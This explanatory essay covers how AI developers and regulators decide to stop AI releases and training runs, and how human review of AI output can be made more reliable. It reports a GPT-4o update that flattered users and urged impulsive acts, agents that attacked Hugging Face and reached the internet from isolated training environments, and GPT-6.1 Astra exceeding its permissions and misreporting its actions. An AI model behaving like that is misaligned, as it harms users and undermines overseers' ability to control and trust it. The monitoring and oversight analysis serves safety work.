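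This would separate the evaluator, who gathers the evidence, from the agency, which decides what to do about it. Besides providing legal authority, the separation would make it easier for the evaluator to report doubtful findings. An evaluator who could personally block a release would face enormous pressure from the developer, and might become reluctant to report such findings for fear of causing a costly delay. An evaluator who only has to report accurately can include them and say that they are doubtful.

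The proposal comes from a company that the rules would govern and that might cope with them more easily than smaller competitors. The proposal would also require far more evaluators than there are now. If the agency had to wait months for one of the few qualified teams, it would come under pressure to accept tests as short as Apollo's test of Astra.

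## Who can order a stop, and when do they use that power?

When a tester or an outside evaluator reports a possible fault, somebody else usually decides whether to stop the model. That person has to weigh a warning that may be mistaken against the certain drawbacks of a delay. OpenAI has described one such decision in some detail, its April 2025 launch of a GPT-4o update that flattered users.

### The GPT-4o decision

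The automated evaluations and the user trial favoured a launch. Only the expert testers who thought the model "felt" slightly off gave OpenAI a reason to wait, and they couldn't point to a failed test. They were experienced model designers who knew OpenAI's guidelines for how its models should behave, and they had spent time talking to the model in sessions that OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks".

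OpenAI therefore had to decide whether to hold back the update based on these impressions alone. It launched the update because users in the trial had responded well. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, staff could see that something was wrong, and late that night they changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April, they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

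OpenAI writes that, besides flattering users excessively, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, which could endanger people who came to it with mental health problems. The company later called the launch "the wrong call" and said it should have paid closer attention to the testers.

OpenAI's procedures had also put the testers at a disadvantage. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. OpenAI had some tests for invented facts and deception, but used them more to track progress than to block launches. Concerns about a model's personality could not formally block a launch, so the testers needed someone to make an exception.

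After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch. It also committed to blocking launches based on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when user trials look good.

OpenAI doesn't say who made the decision, how many testers had doubts or how strongly they expressed them. It also doesn't say how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine. The company had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. If testers had complained about all of them, the decision-maker would have learned very little from one more complaint.

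### How strong must a warning be?

Suppose a release has a serious fault with probability p. Delaying it costs C, and if the fault is real, the delay avoids a loss of L. Delaying saves pL on average, so it is worthwhile when pL is greater than C, or

p > C/L

In the earlier example of a tester who suspects a fault, the delay would cost $5 million and the fault would do $100 million of damage. The delay would cost one-twentieth as much as the damage, so the company should delay whenever the probability of a serious fault is above 5%, even if it believes the fault probably doesn't exist.

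Now suppose that 2% of releases have a serious fault, and that testers flag 40% of the faulty releases and 10% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 releases, they flag 8 of the 20 faulty ones and 98 of the 980 sound ones, so a flagged release has a 7.5% chance (8/106) of being faulty. That is above the bar, so the company should delay even though the testers are probably wrong.

Good results elsewhere cancel the warning only if those tests could have detected the kind of fault the testers are worried about. The table continues the example with invented figures. We assume that the results are independent of one another once we know whether the release is faulty.

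| Evidence | Share of faulty releases with this last result | Share of sound releases with this last result | Probability of a serious fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | 2% |
| Testers flag the release | 40% | 10% | 7.5% |
| Testers flag it, but it passes a test that doesn't measure the fault | 95% | 95% | 7.5% |
| Testers flag it, but users like it | 80% | 60% | 9.8% |
| Testers flag it, but it passes a test aimed at the fault | 20% | 95% | 1.7% |

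The fourth row is the closest to the GPT-4o case. People tend to enjoy flattery, so a sycophantic update may do better in a user trial than a sound one, and a good result would then be evidence that the update is sycophantic. OpenAI believes something similar happened in training, where it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The trial results that led OpenAI to launch the update may therefore have been a reason for more caution.

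As the last row shows, a sycophancy test could have justified overriding the testers' doubts. OpenAI had no such test in its launch process, but it could have paused briefly to make one. Suppose the test costs $500,000 in delay, catches 80% of faulty releases and wrongly fails 5% of sound ones. Testing a release that testers have flagged, and delaying it only if it fails, then saves about $5 million on average after costs, compared with about $2.5 million for delaying it straight away. A vague warning is often a good reason to spend a few days investigating it.

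L is the loss that the delay avoids, which may be less than the total harm the fault could do. Because OpenAI could withdraw GPT-4o within days, holding it back would have prevented only a few days of harm. A developer who publishes a model's weights, the numbers anyone needs to run it, can't take them back. Developers should therefore need less doubt to stop a release of weights than to stop a release they can reverse.

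The 2% is the weak point of this method because nobody knows the true share of releases with a serious fault, and a decision-maker who wants to launch can choose a lower figure. At 1%, the testers' flag would raise the probability to only 3.9%, below the threshold. The calculation is still useful because people who disagree have to say which number they dispute.

### The cost of stopping too often

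If the company in the example follows the testers' flags, it will delay 106 of its 1,000 releases at a cost of $530 million and avoid $800 million of damage. This is a good policy, but 98 of the 106 delays will turn out to be unnecessary. Managers who remember those 98 may start to discount the testers' warnings.

Testers can make this worse by objecting more readily. Suppose they try to catch more faults and now flag 60% of faulty releases, but also 30% of sound ones. Only 3.9% of flagged releases are then faulty, so a flag no longer justifies a $5 million delay. A rational manager would stop acting on the testers' reports, even though the testers catch more faults than before.

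Needless stops can also reduce safety directly, for example by delaying someone who is fixing a known weakness in a computer system. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that the safeguards for GPT-6 Astra may slow or halt legitimate work, including work to defend computer systems against attack. If a monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but in software that uses the model directly, the task stops.

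Watching AI systems for reasons to stop them takes substantial computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring models adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run them.

Smaller stops disrupt less work, so a weaker warning is enough to justify one. For example, a company could pause one suspicious run for half an hour instead of halting a whole project.

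### OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI several times stopped work because of evidence that it might once have considered too weak. On 7 August, it announced that it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability, at which a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company expanded its testing and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements.

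"Cannot rule out" is a low threshold, and OpenAI acted before it had established that Astra was dangerous. Further tests confirmed the concern by 1 September. Acting early fits the stopping rule, since pausing some internal work does little harm compared with another break-in. But OpenAI made the decision less than three weeks after discovering that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, so the episode doesn't show how it would treat a similar doubt if there had been no recent attack.

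On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed a broader pause. For two weeks, it had stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results, on its latest models intended for release. It used the time to strengthen its isolated test environments and extend its monitoring. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, and some smaller experimental runs for longer.

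Days earlier, Anthropic had insisted that its safeguards were good enough that it didn't need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By the end of the month, Anthropic had disclosed its own several-week pause in some higher-risk training, in the post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

OpenAI also stopped a training run on 20 September, after an agent reached a public chatbot although it should have had no internet access. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that a monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. This was far quicker than in June, when staff let a run continue after an alert. OpenAI now gives staff 30 minutes to show that a severe alert is false, much less time than it took to stop this run, but Mint doesn't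 say whether this alert was severe.

OpenAI then paused all training of its most capable models, along with evaluations and other work in which those models used tools. It resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it fixed the flaws they found. Looking for unknown weaknesses before restarting was a clear improvement on July, when OpenAI repaired the one weakness it knew about and restarted, and agents were back on the internet within two days.

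OpenAI itself decided when the repairs were good enough. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its product safeguards, but they had not verified this when they published their findings on 22 October. Restarting too early can undo the benefit of a well-judged stop, so outside evaluators may be as useful at the end of a pause as before a release.

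### Stopping within 35 seconds

In November, OpenAI introduced a system that makes stops easier to carry out. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central service that tracks the company's research jobs and can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Each job has an identification number, and whenever it requests output from a model, the software running the model checks with Control Room that the job still has permission. If a researcher or a monitoring system has ended the job, the model produces nothing more for it. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that all requests fail if Control Room breaks down.

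This lets a program order a stop without waiting for a person, which helps when agents act several times a minute. It also addresses a problem OpenAI had in July, when, nine days after discovering the incident, it was still finding places where one of its models was running.

CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the 35 seconds begin only after the decision to stop, whether a person or an automatic system makes it. On 20 September, more than two hours passed between the alert and the end of the run. Control Room would have saved nearly all of that time if staff spent it trying to shut the run down, but almost none if they spent it deciding whether to do so. CIOL adds that OpenAI has not published how often it has used the system or how many false alerts have led to a stop. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI has set a sensible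 threshold for its automatic stops.

### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

The best evidence that OpenAI now lets a model's behaviour block a launch is its decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra. The company had intended to release the model in October 2026 but shelved it on 28 September, the day before its annual developer conference. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model had done worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*. The model sometimes exceeded its permissions and didn't always report its actions accurately.

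The model had also improved in that it was less likely to give up when a task became difficult. Mint reports that OpenAI had to choose between making the model more persistent and making sure it didn't act unsafely or without permission. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). On 18 November, OpenAI still gave it as an example of a model it was holding back.

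The two launch decisions differ in ways that made the later stop easier:

| | GPT-4o update, April 2025 | GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of a fault | Testers' impressions | Worse results in two safety evaluations |
| Evidence against a fault | Good evaluations and a successful user trial | Improvement on difficult tasks, which doesn't bear on the fault |
| Could the concern formally block a launch? | No | Yes |
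| Recent events | No comparable incident | Break-in at Hugging Face and a training pause |
| Decision | Launch, then withdraw | Withhold |

OpenAI has therefore kept the part of its promise to treat deception and similar behaviour as a reason to block a launch. It has also extended this to earlier stages, as its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra lists an alignment evaluation that could block even internal use of the model.

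OpenAI also promised to block a launch on qualitative signals even when the measurements looked good. GPT-6.1 Astra didn't test that promise, because its measurements looked bad. OpenAI doesn't appear to have described any launch it stopped mainly because testers felt uneasy. There may have been some, since a company has little reason to announce that it delayed an update over a vague concern and found nothing. So there is no public evidence that the testers of 2025 would win the same argument today, though they would at least have a formal process for making it.

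### Who decides at OpenAI and Anthropic

At OpenAI, the people who find a problem don't decide whether to release the model. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy for the most serious risks, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs. The company's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. If a model reaches the "High" level of a dangerous capability, OpenAI must not release it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development.

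A tester's warning may therefore have to persuade several groups of people in turn. The leadership, which makes the final decision, is also responsible for revenue and for the planned share sale. This affects the stopping rule, because a company's own losses are usually smaller than the total harm. If only $40 million of the $100 million in damage would fall on the company, its leaders should delay, from a purely financial point of view, only when the probability of a fault is above 12.5%. The testers' flag, at 7.5%, would no longer be enough. Leaders could ignore it without being reckless, just by counting the company's costs more carefully than everyone else's.

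More people have the power to stop individual runs. Under the 30-minute rule for severe alerts, OpenAI's safety, security and research teams pause the activity themselves. This division is sensible because a run can do damage within minutes and pausing one needlessly does little harm, whereas a release can usually wait for the leadership to meet.

OpenAI is also shifting the burden of proof to the team that wants to continue. In April 2025, the testers had to give a reason to stop. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, says developers should have to document a model's safety before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. Ideally they would do this with a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable. An unexplained oddity would then be a gap in the team's argument.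 But OpenAI's own staff would still judge whether the argument is good enough.

People who can order a stop also need enough specialists to judge the problem. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

Anthropic's equivalent is its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the 2024 version, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision and were to share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board. The policy also committed Anthropic to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. Such commitments were once common in the industry. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development among the elements that companies'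 policies shared.

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped this commitment. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

The argument for the change is that a pause does little good if a less careful company releases a similar model anyway. In the earlier example, if a competitor would soon cause 80% of the same damage, a delay avoids only $20 million, and the probability of damage needed to justify it rises from 5% to 25%. But every company can reason this way about the others, and if they all do, none of them stops. The company also judges the size of its own lead, at a time when it has a strong interest in the answer.

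The argument also doesn't apply to every danger. Criminals who want help writing malicious software may be able to use a competitor's model if Anthropic withholds its own. But if Anthropic's own agents are attacking another company's servers, stopping them prevents any further damage they would do, whatever competitors are doing. A commitment to pause is therefore easiest to defend for faults in the developer's own training and testing. OpenAI's pauses also took place during training and testing.

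### What the EU's AI Act requires

These company policies are largely voluntary, but the EU's AI Act legally requires human oversight of high-risk systems in use, such as tools for hiring, lending and medical diagnosis. That requirement doesn't cover research runs, so it wouldn't have obliged OpenAI's staff to stop one in June 2026. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* addresses the Act's separate rules on the most powerful models, while its Preparedness Framework covers practices that may go beyond the law.

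Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk systems to build them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, and ignore or reverse that output. They must also be able to bring the system to a halt in a safe state, using a stop button or a similar procedure. The Act mentions automation bias by name and requires that overseers can remain aware of it. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features, two people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

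Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. If the organisation has reason to think the system poses a serious risk, even when used according to the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

For the radiologist who thinks her hospital's tool is missing bleeds, Article 14 would require the provider to give her a way to disregard the tool, and Article 26 would require the hospital to let her do so. The hospital would also have to suspend the tool if it had good reason to believe her.

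Authority may be the most valuable of these requirements, because organisations often leave it out. The EDPS gives the example of England's exam regulator, Ofqual, which used an algorithm in 2020 to adjust the grades of students who couldn't sit their exams. About 40% of them received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

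The requirement about automation bias is weaker, because knowing about a bias doesn't necessarily help people resist it, as the European Commission's own experiment on discrimination showed. The Act also doesn't set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, so a hospital could appoint a trained radiologist with full authority and a working stop button and still not know what share she catches.

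High-risk systems don't yet have to meet these duties. The duties were due to apply to most such systems from August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The new date is 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their purpose, such as those used in hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, which include many medical devices.

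### Can a duty of oversight do harm?

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks rules like these can make matters worse. He analysed 41 policy documents from around the world, many of which called for human oversight or discretion. According to Sterz and colleagues, he objects that there is little evidence that people can do what the rules expect of them. People often accept wrong outputs and override right ones, and measures such as training and confidence scores do not help consistently. A rule that requires oversight may then make a flawed system seem legitimate, because officials can answer any criticism by pointing to the person in charge of checking it.

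The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts important decisions based solely on automated processing, so an organisation may be able to avoid the restriction by adding a person who approves the output. The EDPS describes a tool that police in Durham, in northern England, used to assess the risk that suspects would reoffend. Officers made the final decision but frequently followed the tool's recommendation. The EDPS argues that when people rely this heavily on a system, the organisation should treat it as if it made the decisions by itself.

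Sterz and colleagues accept much of the criticism but consider the evidence mixed. In some studies, operators caught a machine's errors, and researchers are learning what helps them. For example, instead of a single recommendation, a system can offer a short list of answers that is very likely to contain the right one. A person chooses from the list unless it has only one entry, in which case the system decides alone. For certain tasks, people chose more accurately with such a list than without one. However, a person in this role is helping to make the decision rather than guarding against a system that has gone wrong.

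Another reply is that, besides human oversight, the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks, use suitable data, and reach an appropriate level of accuracy and security, so a provider can't excuse an inaccurate system just by having a person oversee it. Green's criticism is stronger against rules that make a system lawful because a person is involved.

Repealing the duty would also leave some people worse off. A radiologist who notices that a tool keeps missing bleeds is better able to act if the law entitles her to override it, even if most of her colleagues would have noticed nothing. The right to stop a system has some value as long as overseers catch some of its errors, provided that nobody accepts a worse tool because a person is overseeing it.

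Green would let institutions rely on human oversight only after they show that people can perform it for the system in question. That would be a demanding condition for hospitals today, since most have probably never measured how often their staff catch their tools' mistakes. A hospital could meet it, but it would have to test its radiologists on cases where it already knows the tool is wrong, before the tool reaches patients.

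## What makes human review more reliable?

A hospital can plant mistakes among its radiologists' cases to measure how many of its AI tool's mistakes they catch. Airports have long done something similar with baggage screeners, so there is good evidence on how well planting mistakes works. Other proposals change the reviewer's task, for example by asking for a judgement earlier, adding a second reviewer or leaving routine decisions to software.

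### Planting errors on purpose

In threat image projection, an airport's X-ray system adds a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife to the picture of a passenger's bag. A screener who sees something suspicious presses a button and learns at once whether the system added it. If it did, the screener checks the picture again without the added image. If not, staff examine the bag itself. The EU requires extra training for screeners who catch too few of the added items, and some airports reward or penalise staff based on their scores.

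Such scores are useful only if people who catch planted images also catch real weapons. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues checked this in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), using four years of records from one airport, where 728 screeners saw about 1.2 million planted items. The airport had also run nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people carried real prohibited items through its checkpoints in their bags, and screeners found the item in 79% of them. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on planted items had about 1.5 times the odds of finding a real one, which is the difference between catching 79% and about 85%. But screeners caught a larger share of planted items than of real ones, so a score of 90% doesn't mean someone would catch 90% of real weapons.

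Seeded errors may also improve performance, because people search less thoroughly when they rarely find anything. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls. One display in ten contained a T, and the students got no feedback. In some sessions, the researchers added 50 displays with known answers and showed the students afterwards what they should have seen. The students then found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays. False alarms stayed below 2.2%, so the students were not just saying yes more often.

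*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier project that tried seven ways to reduce how often people miss rare targets, including having them search in pairs and making them search more slowly. The only one that helped was giving them short bursts of searches with frequent targets and feedback, but this also produced more false alarms.

*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) tested seeding against the system used in the Australian state of Victoria, where two radiologists read each mammogram and a third settles disagreements. In the laboratory version of seeding, only one person searched each image at first, and spent the time this saved on extra images that always contained a target. This raised the share of images with targets from 4% to 44%. People found more of the real targets than under double reading but also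 raised more false alarms, and their ability to tell targets from non-targets was about the same. Seeding therefore probably lowers the reviewer's threshold for reporting a target, but it is less certain that it also improves this ability. A lower threshold is still useful where a miss does far more harm than a false alarm.

The choice of seeds also matters. In a second experiment, Becker and colleagues had people search for both Ts and Os, and the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared among the seeds. Eye tracking in a third experiment may explain this, as it showed that the seeds drew people's eyes towards shapes like the planted ones but did not make them inspect more of the display. A company that plants only file deletions in its operators' work may therefore make them better at noticing deletions but no better at noticing a leaked password.

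### How many seeded errors are enough?

Suppose a reviewer catches a share q of problems in the long run, and her employer plants n of them. The share she catches in the test varies by chance, with a standard deviation of √(q(1 − q)/n). About 95% of the time, it lies within 1.96 standard deviations of q. Setting that distance equal to the margin of error the employer will accept, e, and solving for n gives

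n = 1.96²q(1 − q)/e²

The employer needs 96 seeds if the expected catch rate is 50% and the margin is 10 percentage points. The table lists the number needed in other cases.

| Expected catch rate | Seeds for ±10 points | Seeds for ±5 points | Seeds for ±2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 96 | 384 | 2,401 |
| 80% | 61 | 246 | 1,537 |
| 90% | 35 | 138 | 864 |

An employer that doesn't know what to expect should use the top row, because q(1 − q) is largest at 50%.

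A radiologist who reads 100 scans a day, three of them seeds, takes 32 working days to see 96 seeds. Finding out whether she does worse late in her shift would take about six months, because measuring the difference with a margin of error of 10 percentage points requires 192 seeds from the early hours and 192 from the late ones. A hospital can get an answer for a whole department much faster by pooling everyone's results. Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers used only one seed per person, which was enough to estimate the group's catch rate but far too few to estimate any individual's.

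Ranking individuals requires many seeds as well. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 planted items per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which means that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners and the rest was chance. They advise a reliability of at least 0.8 where a score has consequences for the person. If one test has reliability r₁, a test k times as long has reliability

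r₂ = kr₁/(1 + (k − 1)r₁)

If 100 seeds give a reliability of 0.7, it takes about 171 to reach 0.8 and 386 to reach 0.9. At the airport, the number of planted items needed rose over time. In the last half-year, each screener would have needed 324 for a reliability of 0.8, and 82% had seen fewer. An airport that picks screeners for retraining based on so few items will pick some who were merely unlucky.

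The number probably rose because average scores had climbed towards the maximum, leaving less difference to measure. Scores may have climbed because the screeners became more skilled or because they came to recognise the stored images. The airport replaced at least a tenth of its images each year, but a screener could still see the same ones repeatedly.

The airport's data also lack a false alarm rate. Screeners reject many bags for ordinary reasons, such as a large bottle of liquid, and the system didn't separate these from mistaken alarms. A high score may therefore just mean that a screener rejects a lot of bags. An employer that seeds errors should also include cases it knows to be harmless.

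### When reviewers learn to spot the seeds

A planted error can look fake. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners to rate 600 projected images. By their ratings, 24% of such images had visible flaws, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe. Screeners also often found the scene implausible, as when a gun lay on top of a small purse, where no attacker would hide it. In all, 34% of the images had at least one of the two problems. The share was 65% when the system had projected the item onto loose belongings in a tray and 8% when it had used a bag.

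Screeners who look for such flaws could score well and still miss a real bomb. An employer can reduce this risk by discarding seeds that reviewers find suspiciously easy and taking new ones from real incidents. Using real incidents is easier with AI systems than with luggage, because developers can reuse an agent's past mistakes. But a reviewer who has read about a famous incident may recognise it.

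Reviewers who see many planted errors may start to treat every alarm as a drill, even if the planted errors are perfectly realistic. If a company plants three errors in every 100 cases and real ones occur once in 10,000, its reviewers will see 300 planted errors for each real one. Airport screeners find out immediately whether an object was planted, but Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who learns it wasn't may assume the bag is safe. They recommend adding frequent covert tests with real objects to keep screeners expecting real threats.

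Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors in the output of AI agents and giving reviewers who miss them a break, a different task or retraining. They accept that this is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could misuse the data to judge performance. Reviewers would then have a reason to get better at spotting planted errors instead of real ones. Paying reviewers to find planted errors, as Yin and colleagues favour, has the same weakness. Whoever runs the scheme must also remove every planted error before it does harm. An airport can erase a fake gun projected onto an X-ray image, but a hospital would have to make sure that a planted false diagnosis never reached a patient's file.

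### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

People who see a machine's answer first tend to look for reasons to agree with it, so several researchers have tried making them think first. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this with 199 people in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Participants were asked to make meals healthier by replacing an ingredient high in carbohydrates, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to choose an ingredient before they saw the AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. Others had to wait for the suggestion or ask for it.

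People followed wrong suggestions less often with these designs than when they saw the suggestion immediately, along with an explanation or a note on the AI's confidence. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this most. The designs also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than those who don't, so they may do the least for the reviewers who most need help. If a software company lets its customers switch such a feature off, many probably will.

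In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues studied how 19 veterinary radiologists used an AI's advice. Those who had to record provisional findings before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong, but they were not clearly better at telling good advice from bad. They also considered the AI less useful, and when they disagreed with it, they were less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Recording their own findings first did not make the task take longer.

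People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Becker and colleagues list several measures that failed to remove this effect, including making people wait without asking them to commit to an answer. They also describe an experiment in which people had to pick the item most like the target instead of saying whether the target was there. This eliminated the extra misses, but people picked something in every display, so each display without a target produced what amounted to a false alarm. When a later experiment also asked people to decide whether the item they had picked was the target, the extra misses returned. Asking a reviewer to name the most suspicious part of a plan may therefore get her to look at it, but she could still wrongly decide not to object.

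Forming a judgement before seeing the AI's is also awkward for an operator who supervises an AI agent. A radiologist can read a scan unaided, but the operator can't guess the agent's next 50 commands. But she can decide beforehand what the agent must not touch, such as customer data or the live database, and compare its requests with that list. Mitchell and colleagues suggest prompting the user at important moments with questions such as "what evidence would change your mind?" Their paper is a review and an argument with no experiment of its own, so it gives no evidence on whether tired operators would answer thoughtfully.

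### Fewer and weightier decisions

An operator who gets dozens of approval prompts an hour can't think hard about each one. Some proposals give her fewer decisions and more information for each. She might approve a plan once, let the agent carry out the harmless steps, and then review the finished changes all at once. Claude Code users do seem to engage with plans.

An operator who approves an agent's plan may never find out if the agent then does something else. Plan review therefore works best when software compares each action with the plan and asks for approval again if the agent departs from it. Reviewing finished work in batches comes too late to stop anything irreversible. Mitchell and colleagues combine batch review with fixed limits on what the agent may do without approval, which would cover irreversible actions.

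Ranking cases by risk lets reviewers focus on the ones most likely to be dangerous. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 20 are dangerous, and a reviewer has time to check 500. If she picks them at random, she will see one dangerous action on average. If a risk score places 16 of the 20 among the top 500, and she catches 60% of the ones she sees, she will stop nine or ten. Dangerous actions will also make up 3.2% of what she reads instead of 0.2%, which should help her stay attentive.

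The other four dangerous actions are among the 9,500 that nobody reads. If she read a random sample of 100 from those 9,500, she would have only about a 4% chance of seeing any of the four. A company can learn more about what its risk score misses by planting dangerous actions and checking where the score ranks them.

Reviewers also need to accept that they won't check everything. In the workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, 12 experienced graders in psychology and computer science oversaw an AI that had marked students' tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, less than 15 seconds per answer. Most began by regrading the answers themselves, which they later described as inefficient and frustrating. Some chose the answers that were easiest or most enjoyable to check, which isn't a good way to find the worst mistakes.

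The graders then designed a better screen on paper. They wanted to sort answers by importance, for example by showing students just below the pass mark, and to see where the AI was least confident. Two of the four groups removed the option to accept or reject each answer, so that reviewers would not feel they had to check every answer. Other suggestions included reminders to take breaks and ways to discuss odd answers with colleagues.

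These ideas came from people who had just tried the job, but they were only designs, and the study didn't measure whether any of them raised the catch rate. Removing the accept button has a drawback, because the record no longer shows whether a reviewer agreed with an answer or never opened it. Sorting by the AI's confidence helps only if the AI tends to be unsure when it is wrong.

### Breaks, rotation and practice without AI

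Airports limit how long screeners spend at the X-ray machine. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, staff usually changed position about every 20 minutes. CASRA (2018), a Swiss security research centre, describes a study that gives some support for such short spells. When the workload was high, airport screeners' detection fell after ten minutes. Rotation need not take many extra staff if the other positions involve useful work, but it is harder to arrange for a programmer who supervises a coding agent alone.

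The most direct evidence that people monitor automation better after doing the task themselves comes from a flight simulator study. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*, had people fly while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and sometimes failed. At first, people seldom noticed the failures. Some then had to monitor the gauges by themselves for ten minutes. After the automation took over again, this group detected significantly more of its failures, while a comparison group that had never taken over did not show this gain.

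The short interruption improved people's attention to the automation without extra staff. This is promising for AI oversight, but the gauge task was simple enough for people to take over in a moment. A programmer would need much longer to take over from an agent halfway through a large change.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular work without AI for another reason, to prevent deskilling. For a hospital, this might mean one day a week on which radiologists read scans unaided. If the tool is good, the hospital accepts some extra missed findings on those days in return for better reviewers later. Nobody can say whether the exchange is worthwhile until trials show how much skill doctors lose and how much practice restores it.

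Employers could also wait for signs of fatigue instead of following a timetable. A reviewer might, for example, spend less and less time on each case but approve as many as before. Mitchell and colleagues propose two new measures, both untested. One is whether a reviewer asks for more information as the stakes rise, and the other is whether an agent's style grows more confident or easier to skim as its user tires. A fast reviewer may just be experienced, so an employer would need to plant errors in some cases to find out what the signs mean.

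### A second reviewer

How many more problems a second reviewer catches depends on whether the two people miss the same ones. Suppose that each catches 60% of problems and wrongly objects to 10% of harmless cases, and that either can order a stop. In the table, their false alarms are assumed to be independent.

| Who reviews | Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second also misses | Joint catch rate | Joint false alarm rate | Sensitivity d′ |
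|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | – | 60% | 10% | 1.5 |
| Two people, independent misses | 40% | 84% | 19% | 1.9 |
| Two people, overlapping misses | 70% | 72% | 19% | 1.5 |
| Two people, identical misses | 100% | 60% | 19% | 1.1 |

If the second reviewer misses 70% of what the first missed, the pair catches more problems but is no better at telling problems from harmless cases. One reviewer could achieve much the same by objecting more readily. In the last row, the second reviewer adds only false alarms.

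Chen and Howe report an earlier finding that when one reviewer misses a rare target, a second reviewer tends to miss it too. Becker and colleagues consider it unclear whether a second reviewer helps, because one study found that double reading reduced misses of rare targets and another found that it didn't. The EU's requirement that two people confirm a biometric match may therefore add less protection than it appears to.

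An employer can reduce the overlap by choosing people with different training or giving them different information. For a risky software change, one reviewer might read the code while the other tests what the program does without having seen the code. Neither should see the other's verdict before reaching their own, for the same reason that a reviewer shouldn't see the AI's. A second reviewer roughly doubles the work, so using one makes most sense for the few actions that could do great or lasting damage.

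### Critiques and debate

One proposal for reviewing work that people couldn't have produced themselves is to have another AI model point out possible faults, so that the reviewer has to check only specific claims. It is much easier to test whether line 40 of a program fails on an empty list than to search the whole program for faults.

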